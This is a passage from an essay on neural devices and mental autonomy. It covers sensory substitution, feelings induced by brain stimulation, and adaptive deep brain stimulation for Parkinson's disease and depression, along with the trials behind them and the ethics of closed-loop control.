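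Deroy and Auvray think using a sensory substitution device is more like reading than like seeing or touching. A child learning to read already understands spoken words. She learns a second route to their meanings, first letter by letter and then at a glance, until she sees words rather than black shapes. Similarly, a user of The vOICe already knows what a plant or a right angle is and learns to reach that knowledge through a code.

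This explains why users need training and often need to have the rules explained to them. It also explains why they learn new objects faster when the objects belong to a category they have practised, which suggests that they draw on what they know about things as well as on the sound. The skill is also fragile, and an unfamiliar scene can become noise again, just as a new reader goes back to the letters of a hard word. When Auvray and colleagues asked sighted users of The vOICe what it was like, many compared locating an object to seeing and identifying one to hearing. Some said it was like having sonar.

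The 2025 experiment by Kucinkas and colleagues adds to the case that using the device is like reading. One group learned the usual code and another learned a reversed one, in which the software scanned from top to bottom and pitch stood for left and right, so the L would be a low hum that ends in a chord. If the device relied on a natural link between high notes and high places, the reversed code should have been harder to learn. Both groups learned within 30 minutes and could recognise some images they had never heard before, but a control group whose images each had an arbitrary tone could not recognise new ones. This suggests that the code is a convention, like an alphabet.

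However, the groups had only 20 people each. The usual code came out nine percentage points ahead, and although that difference wasn't statistically significant, it could reflect a real advantage. Stiles and Shimojo had earlier found that a similar swap made the sounds harder to interpret.

Reading is probably the better model for The vOICe, and Deroy and Auvray themselves say the analogy suits sound better than touch. The chair presents a square as a square on the user's back, so the user has less of a code to learn. Hurley and Noë's account is more convincing for the chair, though it depends heavily on reports that nobody has tested well.

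### Quick to take in, easy to take off

Both accounts allow that interpretation can become automatic, which is a problem for the idea that influence through the senses leaves time for judgement while influence through electrodes doesn't. The vibrating chair is an indirect influence on Bublitz's definition, because its signals arrive through the skin. Yet a trained user may recognise a telephone without consciously thinking about the vibration. The men who used a tablet to adjust the touch sensations evoked by stimulation often took minutes over a single sensation, even though the current went straight into the brain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had asked them to deliberate and they might also become faster with years of use. But it shows that interpretation can become automatic without an implant.

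Recognising the object becomes automatic, but the user can still ask whose telephone it is, just as a fluent reader who can't help understanding "take a break" can still decide to carry on. Recognition also doesn't necessarily bring the usual feelings. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues report that experienced blind users could perceive faces but were disappointed to feel no emotion when they perceived a wife's or girlfriend's face. They compare this to swearing in a language learned as an adult, which lacks the force it has in one's own. A few anecdotes can't show that learned channels are always emotionally flat, and a blind baby using one of the devices smiled when he recognised a toy. But such a device would probably be a poor way to change a user's mood.

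The user can also change or stop the input by pointing the camera elsewhere, leaning forward from the chair or taking the display off her tongue. Hurley and Noë accept that a trained user may still feel the vibration if she attends to it, so she can sometimes switch from perceiving a telephone to feeling the vibration. These options don't depend on how quickly she interprets the signal. An expert who recognises a cup in a second can take the device off as easily as a beginner who needs 15 minutes.

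The device leaves the first and last points of refusal largely intact, but it can weaken the two in between. If software between the camera and the vibrators added a chair that wasn't in the room, a beginner still puzzling over the pattern might notice something odd about it, but an expert would probably walk around the chair. She could check by reaching out a hand, and she could end the deception by switching off the device, but she would need a reason to do either.

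## Moods, urges and intentions produced by stimulation

Someone who doubts that a chair is in front of her can try to touch it, but she has no similar test for a mood. If stimulation makes her gloomy or determined, she can only ask herself whether she has a reason to feel that way, and she may find one even if it didn't cause the feeling.

Most of the evidence comes from patients who were awake during brain surgery or while doctors tested their implants. Before removing a tumour or the tissue that causes seizures, surgeons stimulate the surrounding area to find out what it does. After implanting DBS electrodes, doctors try different contacts to see which works best. These tests very occasionally produce an emotion or an urge.

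### Patients who noticed an outside cause

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy under local anaesthetic. When he stimulated the motor cortex and a patient's hand moved, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. This is consistent with later work, including *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, according to which people may feel that movements produced by stimulating this area are imposed on them from outside.

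Another of Penfield's patients heard music so lifelike that the patient accused him of secretly turning on a radio, as W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* recounts. The patient was right to suspect Penfield, who was producing the music by stimulating the patient's brain, and could have asked him to stop.

Urges can also feel foreign. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary movements. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that people felt an urge to move a particular part of the body at low currents, and that the muscles there contracted at higher currents. In *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (2009), the science writer Ed Yong describes these urges as irrepressible and beyond the patients' own will. But *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes that patients can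 also regard movements produced by stimulating this area as their own.

A more recent patient was anxious about her coming epilepsy surgery when researchers stimulated her cingulum, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain. She broke into a smile and began to laugh. "I'm kind of like smiling because I can't help it," she said in Discover's *In a New Experiment, Scientists Used Jolts of Electricity*. She also judged other people's faces to be happier during stimulation, according to Neuroscience News' *Laughter May Be the Best Medicine…For Brain Surgery*. So a person can recognise that a mood is artificial while it still affects how she sees things.

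### Laughter with a reason attached

In 1998 Fried and colleagues reported on A.K., a young patient with epilepsy who laughed and felt amused when they stimulated her left superior frontal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe. Each time, Fried asked her what was so funny, and she named whatever she was looking at. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, she told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

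The usual interpretation is that the current caused the amusement and A.K. then attributed it to the nearest object. In a later BBC video, though, she said the situation wasn't funny, "but it was funny because I was laughing". *Neural correlates of laughter and humour*, by Wild, Rodden and colleagues, points out that she may have become amused by noticing her own laughter. Fried's question also invited her to give a reason, and "nothing" would have been an odd answer from someone who was laughing. Still, none of her explanations at the time mentioned the electrode.

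A second patient came closer to the truth. *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who laughed all six times the researchers passed 6 milliamps through a contact in her left inferior frontal gyrus, near an area that handles speech. The tests took place on two days, and she didn't know they were using the same contact. Her laugh sounded like her usual one and sometimes made the doctors and technicians laugh too.

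She said it was as if somebody was joking with her about something, but she couldn't say what the joke was. She also told the team, "you guys are making me laugh." They were, by stimulating her brain, though she probably meant that they were being funny. She had noticed that she had no reason to laugh, whereas A.K. had supplied one.

### Despair and determination

The best-known case of sudden despair comes from a 1999 report by Bejjani and colleagues, which the psychiatrist Barbara Schildkrout retells in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause*. Doctors were testing the new DBS electrodes of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Within five seconds after they switched on the lowest contact on the left, in the substantia nigra, she leaned to one side and began to cry.

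When they asked why, she said, "I'm fed up with life, I've had enough." She called everything useless and herself worthless, but didn't mention the stimulator. Her doctors switched off the current, and the despair lifted within 90 seconds. For about the next five minutes she was mildly euphoric and playfully pulled the examiner's tie, and she remembered the whole episode afterwards.

With her permission, the doctors repeated the stimulation twice, with the same result. Sham stimulation, in which they only pretended to switch on the current, had no effect. Stimulation through a contact two millimetres higher relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without affecting her mood, so distress about the surgery or the illness is a poor explanation.

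Simmons and Dashtipour (2015), in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, measured a similar episode in another patient, who became depressed within 90 seconds. His score on a depression questionnaire was 15 before stimulation, 19 during it and 6 afterwards. The rise was much smaller than the fall that followed, so the scores are less dramatic than the description. Relief that the episode was over may explain some of the fall.

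Stimulation can lift a mood just as suddenly. In Toronto in 2003, doctors testing DBS for depression gradually raised the current and asked a woman whether she noticed anything different. They recalled in Scientific American that she described the room as going from "black-and-white to color". Like A.K., she described a change in her surroundings.

Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) produced a more complicated state in two people with epilepsy by stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain (*The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation of the human cingulate*). The patients expected a challenge and felt determined to overcome it. One felt shakiness in his chest and a sense of foreboding, but was positive about whatever was coming (Scientific American's *Will to Persevere Can Be Triggered by Electric Stimulation*). Neither felt anything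 similar when the researchers stimulated sites five millimetres away or only pretended to stimulate (HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*).

The stimulation made the man feel determined, but not to do anything in particular. This may well have seemed strange to him in a hospital bed. If a woman with a deadline the next morning felt the same thing, she would probably assume that she was determined to finish her work.

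### Wanting to move

Urges produced by stimulating the supplementary motor area often feel like compulsions. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) found an area where stimulation produced urges that felt more like ordinary intentions. They tested seven people who were awake during operations to remove brain tumours. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips or talk.

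Without prompting, the patients used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to". One man felt a desire to lick his lips. When the researchers raised the current, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He had done neither, and recordings from the patients' muscles showed no activity.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved but firmly denied that they had. One flexed his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but when his surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

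These results seem to show that a current can produce an intention that a person takes to be her own. *Free will debates* objects that nobody tested whether the patients could distinguish a stimulated intention from a real one. This is a serious gap, because a man may say that he wants to lick his lips for lack of a better word, and he might have noticed something odd about the desire if asked to compare it with an ordinary one. One patient also had a tumour close to the stimulation site, which may have reorganised the cortex there, according to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*. The false belief about having talked is harder to explain away, because the patient asked what he had said.

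### Why noticing matters more than strength

A stronger current might be expected to give itself away. At some sites it doesn't.

| Site | Lower current | Higher current | What the person made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area | An urge to move | An actual movement | Often felt it as a compulsion |
| Inferior parietal cortex | A desire to move | A false belief of having moved | Took it as their own doing |
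| Premotor cortex | A movement | A stronger movement | Didn't know they had moved |

A person who recognises a powerful urge as foreign can tell her doctor, ask for a different setting or try to hold still, but someone who feels mild amusement and credits it to the people around her has no reason to do any of these things. She has lost the second point of refusal, noticing the source, and this also undermines the third. A.K. could still judge whether the surgeons were funny, but that was the wrong question, since they weren't why she was laughing.

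This complicates the claim that stimulation bypasses judgement. The current did bypass A.K.'s judgement when it made her laugh, but she then used her judgement to find a plausible explanation, which helped to hide the real cause. Levy could reply that people misread their ordinary moods too. A man who has slept badly may blame his irritation on a colleague's email, and a clever writer could take advantage of that mistake. But he can usually work out that he is tired by thinking about his night, whereas A.K. could not have identified the electrode as the cause by thinking about her day.

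The strength of an induced feeling still matters in other ways. The woman with Parkinson's disease would have suffered even if she had known why she was crying, and nobody can calmly assess a feeling that makes them want to die. But her doctors could see that something was wrong and switch off the current, whereas a slight, pleasant change of mood might not prompt anyone to look.

### When the change lasts

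These effects mostly ended within minutes, but patients with DBS may have the current on all day for years. Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues (2009), in *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation*, describe a 58-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who felt severe fear during test stimulation. After the operation he moved very well but developed a major depression that resisted treatment. The depression disappeared abruptly and completely when his doctors switched to a different contact on the electrode.

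His depression evidently looked enough like ordinary depression for doctors to treat it as such before reprogramming the stimulator solved the problem. This mistake is easy to make because Parkinson's disease often causes depression by itself, and a sudden cut in medication after surgery may do so too. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression among the most frequent psychiatric disorders after this treatment, but some patients who were already depressed improved with DBS. Neither doctors nor patients can therefore assume that the stimulator is causing a low mood.

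People sometimes want to keep a feeling even when they know that stimulation is causing it. *How happy is too happy?* (Synofzik et al., 2012) describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. He grew happier as his doctors raised the voltage. They chose a moderate setting, and he later asked for a higher one, though his symptoms were already under control. They declined. He knew the stimulation was influencing him and endorsed it, which would satisfy Frankfurt, but the stimulation may also have shaped his judgement when he asked for more. He may therefore have needed the protection of having doctors control the settings, even though he didn't want it.

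### Does DBS change personality?

Some patients say that stimulation has changed who they are. *The Negative Dimension* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) collects reports from people who felt "like a machine" after DBS for Parkinson's disease or no longer recognised themselves. It also describes a man whose stimulator successfully treated his Tourette's syndrome but who, a year after the operation, would slip into a childish state when his doctors raised the amplitude. When they lowered it again, he returned to normal with no memory of what had happened, so he could hardly have objected to it afterwards unless somebody told him.

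Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people with Parkinson's disease after DBS. Some felt estranged from themselves, but others felt that the stimulator had helped restore them to the person they had been before the disease changed them.

Ethicists who worry about these changes often appeal to psychological continuity. In Derek Parfit's version, a person survives over time through overlapping chains of memories, desires, intentions and other mental connections. A chain is strong enough if the number of connections that hold over any day is at least half the number that hold in the lives of nearly all actual people. Pugh thinks DBS is very unlikely to break that many connections, since there is little evidence that it typically affects a patient's whole psychology. He is probably right, but a patient who says she doesn't recognise herself usually isn't claiming that a different person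 has replaced her.

Ligthart and colleagues therefore also consider Marya Schechtman's narrative account, in which the traits, actions and experiences that belong to a person are the ones she includes in the story of her life. A woman might remember everything from before her operation and still be unable to fit her new indifference to music into that story. This account describes estrangement better than Parfit's threshold does. It also doesn't treat electrodes as a special case, because grief or a new job can leave someone with the same difficulty.

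Gilbert and colleagues nevertheless argue that the evidence for personality change is thin in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They found that the ethical literature relies heavily on speculation and a small number of cases, and includes few first-hand studies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats personality change as a normal result of DBS. But it doesn't show that the patients who felt estranged were mistaken, and Gilbert's own interviews are some of the better evidence that such feelings occur.

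### Feelings without a chosen belief

The striking cases are also rare. Wild and colleagues cite one series in which stimulation made 2 of 75 patients smile and another in which 2 of 106 smiled or laughed. All these patients had epilepsy, a tumour or another serious illness, and their brains may not respond as healthy ones would. The researchers who questioned them usually knew when the current was on, so they could have given hints without meaning to. Sham tests help to rule out the effect of the patient's expectations, but they can't rule out such hints unless the questioner also doesn't know whether the current is on.

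Newer studies are larger and more careful. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026) covers 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and neighbouring precuneus of 63 people. It excludes reports that came during seizures or couldn't be reproduced. *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026) found that bodily sensations such as numbness, heat and itching were the most common responses, although stimulation also affected emotion and memory.

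No experimenter in these cases implanted a belief of their choosing. Desmurget's patient came closest, since he falsely believed that he had talked. But that belief was about what his own body had done a moment earlier, and the researchers had little control over its content beyond choosing where to stimulate. Nobody has used a current to make a patient believe, for example, that her colleagues have gone to bed, whereas an AI can try to do so with one sentence on a screen.

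A.K.'s case suggests a way around this limit. The electrode produced amusement that she attached to things around her, so a person who controlled the electrode and her surroundings might have some influence over what she found funny. Similarly, a company that could lift a user's mood while showing her a product might not need to implant the belief that the product was good. No one appears to have tested this combination, and A.K.'s amusement may have been too brief to leave her with any lasting opinion of the surgeons.

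## When an algorithm decides when to stimulate

In the cases so far, a doctor or researcher chose when to switch on the current and how strong to make it. In closed-loop stimulation, also called adaptive stimulation, an algorithm makes part of that choice many times a day, mostly while the patient is at home without a clinician watching. The best-established version treats Parkinson's disease and has been available in ordinary clinics since January 2025, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026).

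### Two thresholds and two limits

People with Parkinson's disease usually take medication several times a day. As a dose wears off, they become slow and stiff, and when it peaks, they may make involuntary movements called dyskinesia. Brain stimulation at a constant current can be too weak when the dose is wearing off and too strong when it peaks.

Adaptive DBS tries to tell the two states apart by a rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus. The voltage there rises and falls about 13 to 30 times a second, a range called the beta band, and this rhythm tends to be stronger when the patient is slower and stiffer. The commonest algorithm works as follows:

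1. The implanted electrode records the voltage, and the stimulator calculates the strength of the beta rhythm.
2. The algorithm compares that strength with a lower and an upper threshold.
3. If beta is above the upper threshold, the current rises. If beta is below the lower threshold, the current falls. In between, the current stays where it is.
4. The current never goes above or below two fixed limits, whatever the beta reading.

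A clinician sets the thresholds and the limits on the current. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) recorded the beta activity of eight patients for several days each, then set each patient's thresholds so that a quarter of the daytime readings fell below the lower one and a quarter above the upper one. They advise choosing the upper limit when medication has worn off, so that the current is strong enough to control the symptoms, and the lower limit when medication is working, so that the current doesn't cause dyskinesia.

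Suppose the thresholds are 400 and 800 units, the limits are 1.8 and 2.4 milliamps (mA), and the current can change by 0.2 mA after each reading. These numbers are invented, and a real device adjusts more smoothly. A woman starts at 2.0 mA as her morning dose is wearing off, and takes the next dose around the third reading.

| Reading | Beta strength | Comparison | Current afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
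| 1 | 600 | Between the thresholds | 2.0 mA (held) |
| 2 | 900 | Above the upper | 2.2 mA (raised) |
| 3 | 950 | Above the upper | 2.4 mA (raised to the limit) |
| 4 | 880 | Above the upper | 2.4 mA (already at the limit) |
| 5 | 600 | Between the thresholds | 2.4 mA (held) |
| 6 | 350 | Below the lower | 2.2 mA (lowered) |
| 7 | 300 | Below the lower | 2.0 mA (lowered) |

The first and fifth readings are identical, but she gets a different current after each because the algorithm keeps its previous setting when the signal is in the middle range. This stops the current from changing with every small fluctuation in the signal. It also means nobody could work out her current from her brain activity at a single moment.

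The beta signal that controls the current can be wrong. When one of Busch and colleagues' patients walked, the movement disturbed the recording, so the measured beta strength went up and the current followed. Dyskinesia can have the same effect, which is worse because more current can then cause more dyskinesia. The team dealt with the walking problem by recording from the other side of the patient's brain, lowering the upper current limit and making the device wait 3.6 seconds before reacting to a high reading. In some patients beta also drifted over days, so thresholds that fitted one week could be wrong the next. Fleeting and colleagues say the reasons for this drift are still unknown.

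### How well it works for Parkinson's disease

Busch and colleagues' patients already had continuous DBS. They rated their symptoms at home for about two weeks on continuous stimulation and about two weeks on adaptive. Their average rating for overall well-being was 5.9 on continuous and 6.7 on adaptive. Ratings of general movement were also higher on adaptive, though not quite significantly, while tremor and dyskinesia hardly changed. Six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive DBS. One had given up before programming was finished because the extra visits were too much trouble, and another went back to continuous DBS because of persistent difficulty walking.

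Everyone knew which mode was on, and patients needed nearly eight programming visits on average. After that many visits to get a new treatment working, patients have reason to hope it is better, so a rise of less than a point in self-rated well-being isn't strong evidence by itself.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, which enrolled 68 people who were stable on continuous DBS. The trial tested the algorithm with two thresholds and a simpler one with a single threshold, and people who tolerated both spent 30 days on each in random order. Participants kept diaries of their "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, where "on" time means the hours when their symptoms were well controlled. The trial mainly tested whether they would keep nearly as many of these hours as before. Allowing a loss of up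 to two hours a day, a margin the researchers chose afterwards, 91% of people did so with two thresholds and 79% with one.

That shows adaptive DBS is usually not much worse than continuous DBS, a weaker result than its supporters hope for. Bronte-Stewart also reported, in a conference abstract, that people gained an average of 1.4 hours of "on" time a day with the two-threshold algorithm. The change varied so much between people that some probably lost time. Participants didn't know which of the two algorithms they were using, but Fleeting and colleagues point out that they did know when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation. Still, 44 of 45 chose to keep adaptive stimulation for the long-term phase, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had felt worse.

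### A woman with depression

Tremor and stiffness are visible, so a doctor can check the beta signal against them. Depression was harder because nobody had a reliable brain signal for it. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, looked for one in a single patient. She was 36, had been severely depressed since childhood, and had not improved with several combinations of antidepressants or with electroconvulsive therapy.

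Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in regions of her brain involved in emotion. Over ten days, the team stimulated different sites to see which relieved her symptoms, and recorded her brain activity while she repeatedly rated her depression and anxiety. A machine-learning program then compared recordings from her worse and better periods, and could tell them apart with 77% accuracy from fast (gamma-band) activity in her amygdala alone. Stimulation worked best elsewhere, in and around the ventral striatum, which is part of the reward system.

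The team removed the temporary electrodes and implanted a NeuroPace device, designed for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala and one in the ventral striatum. Whenever gamma activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold, the device stimulated the ventral striatum for six seconds at 1 mA.

She couldn't feel these bursts. When the researchers doubled the current or used other contacts, she could tell the stimulation was on, and in some tests it then helped her less. So they had a medical reason to choose a setting she wouldn't notice.

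On one short questionnaire, her depression score dropped from 12 to 1 by the morning after the system started. On the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, a common measure in depression trials, it dropped from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. The device detected the signal an average of 468 times a day, but the team capped treatment at 300 bursts, or 30 minutes, a day to avoid disturbing her sleep.

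This recovery is remarkable, but it is a single case. The clinicians who rated her usually didn't know the settings, but sometimes did. Scangos and colleagues say they weren't testing whether the treatment works in general. The case also can't show that the loop mattered, because 300 bursts at fixed times might have helped her just as much. The number of detections did rise and fall with her daily mood, which suggests that the signal tracked something real.

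### What trials had found by late 2026

The same group, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then studied more patients. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, the trial ends with a blinded stage that compares stimulation triggered by the brain signal with intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule, a comparison the first case lacked. The team's undated slides, Krystal, Chang and colleagues' *PERSONALIZED CLOSED-LOOP DBS FOR SEVERE TREATMENT-RESISTANT MAJOR DEPRESSION*, list six participants but give no results for the group. The trial's page, UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, still invites people to apply. A review from September 2026, *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, still treats the 2021 patient as the landmark. A second trial, UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*,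 will give each person 12 weeks of closed-loop, fixed and sham stimulation.

In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that all six patients in a trial of its DeepAxtiv system had responded and five had gone into remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. The trial had no control group and the team had not published a paper, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The best evidence comes from one woman whose symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulator off and eased when they switched it back on, but Inside BCI found no sign that she did not know when it was off or on.

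Sham groups matter here because some patients respond even to sham stimulation. Krystal and colleagues' slides include the two largest controlled trials of ordinary DBS for depression. In one, 20% of patients responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. In the other, the figures were 20% and 17%. Neither difference was significant. The six out of six in China is far more than either trial would suggest for sham stimulation. But patients in those trials knew their stimulator might be off, whereas the six in China presumably expected theirs to work. The company behind DeepAxtiv plans to start larger trials in 2027.

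### Agreeing to a rule

A patient with continuous DBS doesn't agree to each pulse either, and could hardly do so at more than 100 pulses a second, but she knows that the next hour's stimulation will be the same as the last. A patient with an adaptive device agrees to a policy that gives her more or less current depending on readings she can't see. One researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) said that with adaptive DBS it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

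Another suggested that the device could alert the patient before changing the stimulation and let her override the change. This might suit someone with Parkinson's disease whose current changes a few times a day. Scangos's patient would get up to 300 alerts a day, or about one every three minutes while she was awake, each meaning that the device had detected signs of depression in her brain activity. Like Kiener and Douglas's Maya, she might well prefer not to have them.

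The policy also reflects a judgement about which states are bad. In Parkinson's disease that judgement is fairly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone wants to be stiff, but the beta signal covers only some of what patients care about. The patient who went back to continuous DBS because of trouble with walking had reported better well-being and movement on the adaptive setting.

Moods are more difficult. One of the researchers in Muñoz and colleagues' study imagined a device that detects hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient has a wonderful weekend at a relative's wedding, the device classifies her happiness as a symptom and changes the stimulation, and she becomes depressed or her obsessions return. A device could also respond to ordinary sadness as if it were depression. If Scangos's patient went to a funeral, her amygdala might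 well produce the same gamma activity as it did during her illness, and the device would stimulate her brain in response to grief. The signal had tracked her anxiety as well as her depression, so a justified fear might trigger stimulation too. Fleeting and colleagues describe another candidate signal for depression, a slower rhythm in a different region, that also follows passing states of anxiety.

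On Douglas's criterion, the loop is therefore sensitive to the wrong thing. It responds to how bad she feels, or to something close to it, and would respond the same way whether or not she had a reason to feel bad. The loop is still more discriminating than the continuous stimulation it replaces, because it fires only when the signal appears, while a continuous stimulator would be on at the funeral and at all other times. The patient also helped to define the bad state, because the program learned it from her own ratings. But those ratings covered ten days in hospital, and she may never have been sad there about anything but her illness.

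A few unnecessary bursts of stimulation at a funeral are a minor drawback for somebody who has been severely depressed since childhood. They would matter more in a device for people with milder problems, because more of the sadness it could suppress would be ordinary.

Once the bursts start, she has little chance to resist them individually. She can't feel them, and she would probably attribute any improvement in her mood to her day, much as A.K. credited the surgeons with being funny. If she wanted to stay sad, the signal would persist and the device would keep stimulating until it reached the daily cap. That cap was meant to protect her sleep, but it is also the only part of the system that prevents further stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, limits on the current also restrict the algorithm. For Busch and colleagues' patients who stayed on adaptive DBS, the gap between the limits averaged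 only about 0.6 mA, which left the algorithm little room to do anything a clinician hadn't already approved.

A stimulator can also act in the middle of a choice. Fleeting and colleagues summarise an experiment by Valerie Voon's group in which people with Parkinson's disease played a card game with betting. The researchers had found that theta activity, another slow rhythm, in the subthalamic nucleus predicted whether a player would take a risk. They then programmed a stimulator to deliver current for one second whenever theta rose well above its resting level. The nine players became more cautious than they were without stimulation. Because the comparison was with no stimulation, the result doesn't show that triggering the current by theta made the difference. But it does show that a short burst can change a decision the person is making at that moment, and a player who bet less could easily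 have thought she was just being careful.

### What researchers and patients think

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 people working on adaptive DBS trials, including surgeons, psychiatrists and engineers. When asked about ethical problems, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. More mentioned privacy (91%), safety (83%), consent (74%) and the reliability of automatic programming (65%), and fewer mentioned effects on personality (30%). These percentages don't measure how serious the interviewees thought each problem was.

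The researchers also disagreed about who should have more control. Some wanted patients to be able to reject a change. Others were wary of this when the electrode is in the reward system, because a patient might overuse the stimulation, like Kiener and Douglas's Daniel. One pointed out that patients in these trials have a controller and can return to conventional stimulation at any time. Another worried that doctors might adjust a stimulator remotely whenever they liked unless they needed the patient's permission each time.

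Much less is known about what patients think of automatic adjustment. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that patients seem to understand how the device works and trust the people who control it. Muñoz and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Klein, in which most patients with ordinary DBS said they would rather have a clinician control the settings than do it themselves. This is some evidence that not everyone wants a veto, but trusting a doctor you see every few months is different from trusting a program.

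First-person accounts are rare. Wu Xiaotian, who was depressed for 16 years, calls his implant an "emotional switch" in He's interview *I’ve Implanted a ‘Happiness Switch’ in My Brain*, and says it helped him enjoy company again and run a guesthouse. But Wu is talking about having a stimulator, not about an algorithm that adjusts it. The high number of Parkinson's patients who stayed on adaptive DBS shows that they liked the results. They may not have thought much about who was in control, which seems sensible for a treatment that lets them walk and eat more easily.

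### Controllers that learn

None of this requires much artificial intelligence. The Parkinson's algorithm consists of four numbers and a few rules. Scangos and colleagues used machine learning to find the signal, but the implanted device then compared it with a threshold. Newer systems rely more on learned models.

Some systems use models to recognise what the patient is doing. Fleeting and colleagues report that Eduardo Moraud's team trained a decoder to tell from subthalamic activity whether a person was sitting, standing or walking. The stimulator then switched between a setting for tremor and stiffness and another for walking, which improved both kinds of symptom in three people. Doris Wang's group detected individual steps and raised the current each time the opposite leg swung forward. In a double-blind comparison with continuous DBS, the five people who tried this fell less often.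 In these systems, the model identifies the person's state, but people have chosen the response to each state in advance.

Others use a model to choose the response. Wang's group also fitted a statistical model of how different settings affected each person's walking, and used it to pick the best settings. According to the Hangzhou Daily, the Zhejiang team says its controller predicts how the brain will react, then works backwards from the desired reaction to the settings that should produce it. Wolf-Julian Neumann's team has proposed combining the two approaches, with decoders that recognise many symptoms and a controller that steers current between brain networks as each symptom arises. Fleeting and colleagues say this isn't yet feasible in patients.

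A learned controller changes what the patient agrees to. If her device uses two thresholds, her doctor can tell her exactly what will make the current rise and how far. If it uses a learned controller that works backwards from a goal, he can tell her the goal and the limits, but perhaps not why the current rose at a particular time. A controller that predicted her symptoms well enough could also act before she felt anything, so she would never experience a low mood that she might have wanted to think about. So far the goals have all been physical states, such as a steadier walk or less activity in the amygdala, and none has been to get a patient to believe or buy something.

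Patients might not need a new operation to receive such a controller. According to the Medtronic section of Fleeting and colleagues' report, tens of thousands of people already have stimulators that can record brain activity, and the manufacturer designed its Percept device to accept software upgrades. A patient who agreed to continuous stimulation years ago could receive a learned controller as an update. Without surgery, which would give her an obvious chance to refuse, she could refuse the change only if somebody asked her.

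## How interfaces that only read still influence their users

The user of an interface that only reads brain activity sees or hears the decoder's output and responds to it. Over time, that can change how her neurons fire, what she says and how she thinks of herself. A software update to a stimulator can change what its user feels without her doing anything, which a read-only interface can't do.

### Neurons that learn the device

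For *Operant Conditioning of Cortical Unit Activity* (1969), the physiologist Eberhard Fetz recorded from single neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys and gave the animals food when a neuron he had chosen fired faster. The monkeys could usually follow the neuron's firing rate through clicks or the needle of a meter. After several training sessions, they could raise the firing rate of a newly chosen neuron by 50% to 500%. Fetz sped up the firing by rewarding it, without ever stimulating the neurons.

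A modern decoder uses the joint activity of many neurons, and some joint patterns are much easier to learn than others. Some neurons tend to speed up together while others slow down, so their activity isn't independent. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two monkeys move a cursor using signals from about 90 electrodes. Each day the researchers identified the monkey's usual combinations of activity, then changed the decoder in one of two ways. Either the usual combinations still worked but moved the cursor in different directions, or the monkey needed combinations that its neurons didn't normally produce.

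Both changes made the cursor about equally hard to control at first. Over the next few hundred attempts, the monkeys regained good control when they could reuse their old combinations, but mostly failed when they needed new ones. Sadtler and colleagues suspect that new combinations take several days of practice. So a decoder's designer can't quickly train any pattern they like into a brain, but can still do a lot by rearranging existing ones.

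People adapt too. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* reports an EEG experiment in which users' brain activity became easier for a fixed decoder to classify, even when the decoder relied on a biologically unnatural model. Users' brain activity didn't adapt in this way when the decoder was constantly refitted to it. A device that keeps adjusting to its user may therefore change the user's brain less than one that never adjusts.

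### Two learners and one error

In co-adaptation, the decoder and the user's brain learn at the same time. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) treats them as two players in a game who share an error, the distance between the cursor and its target.

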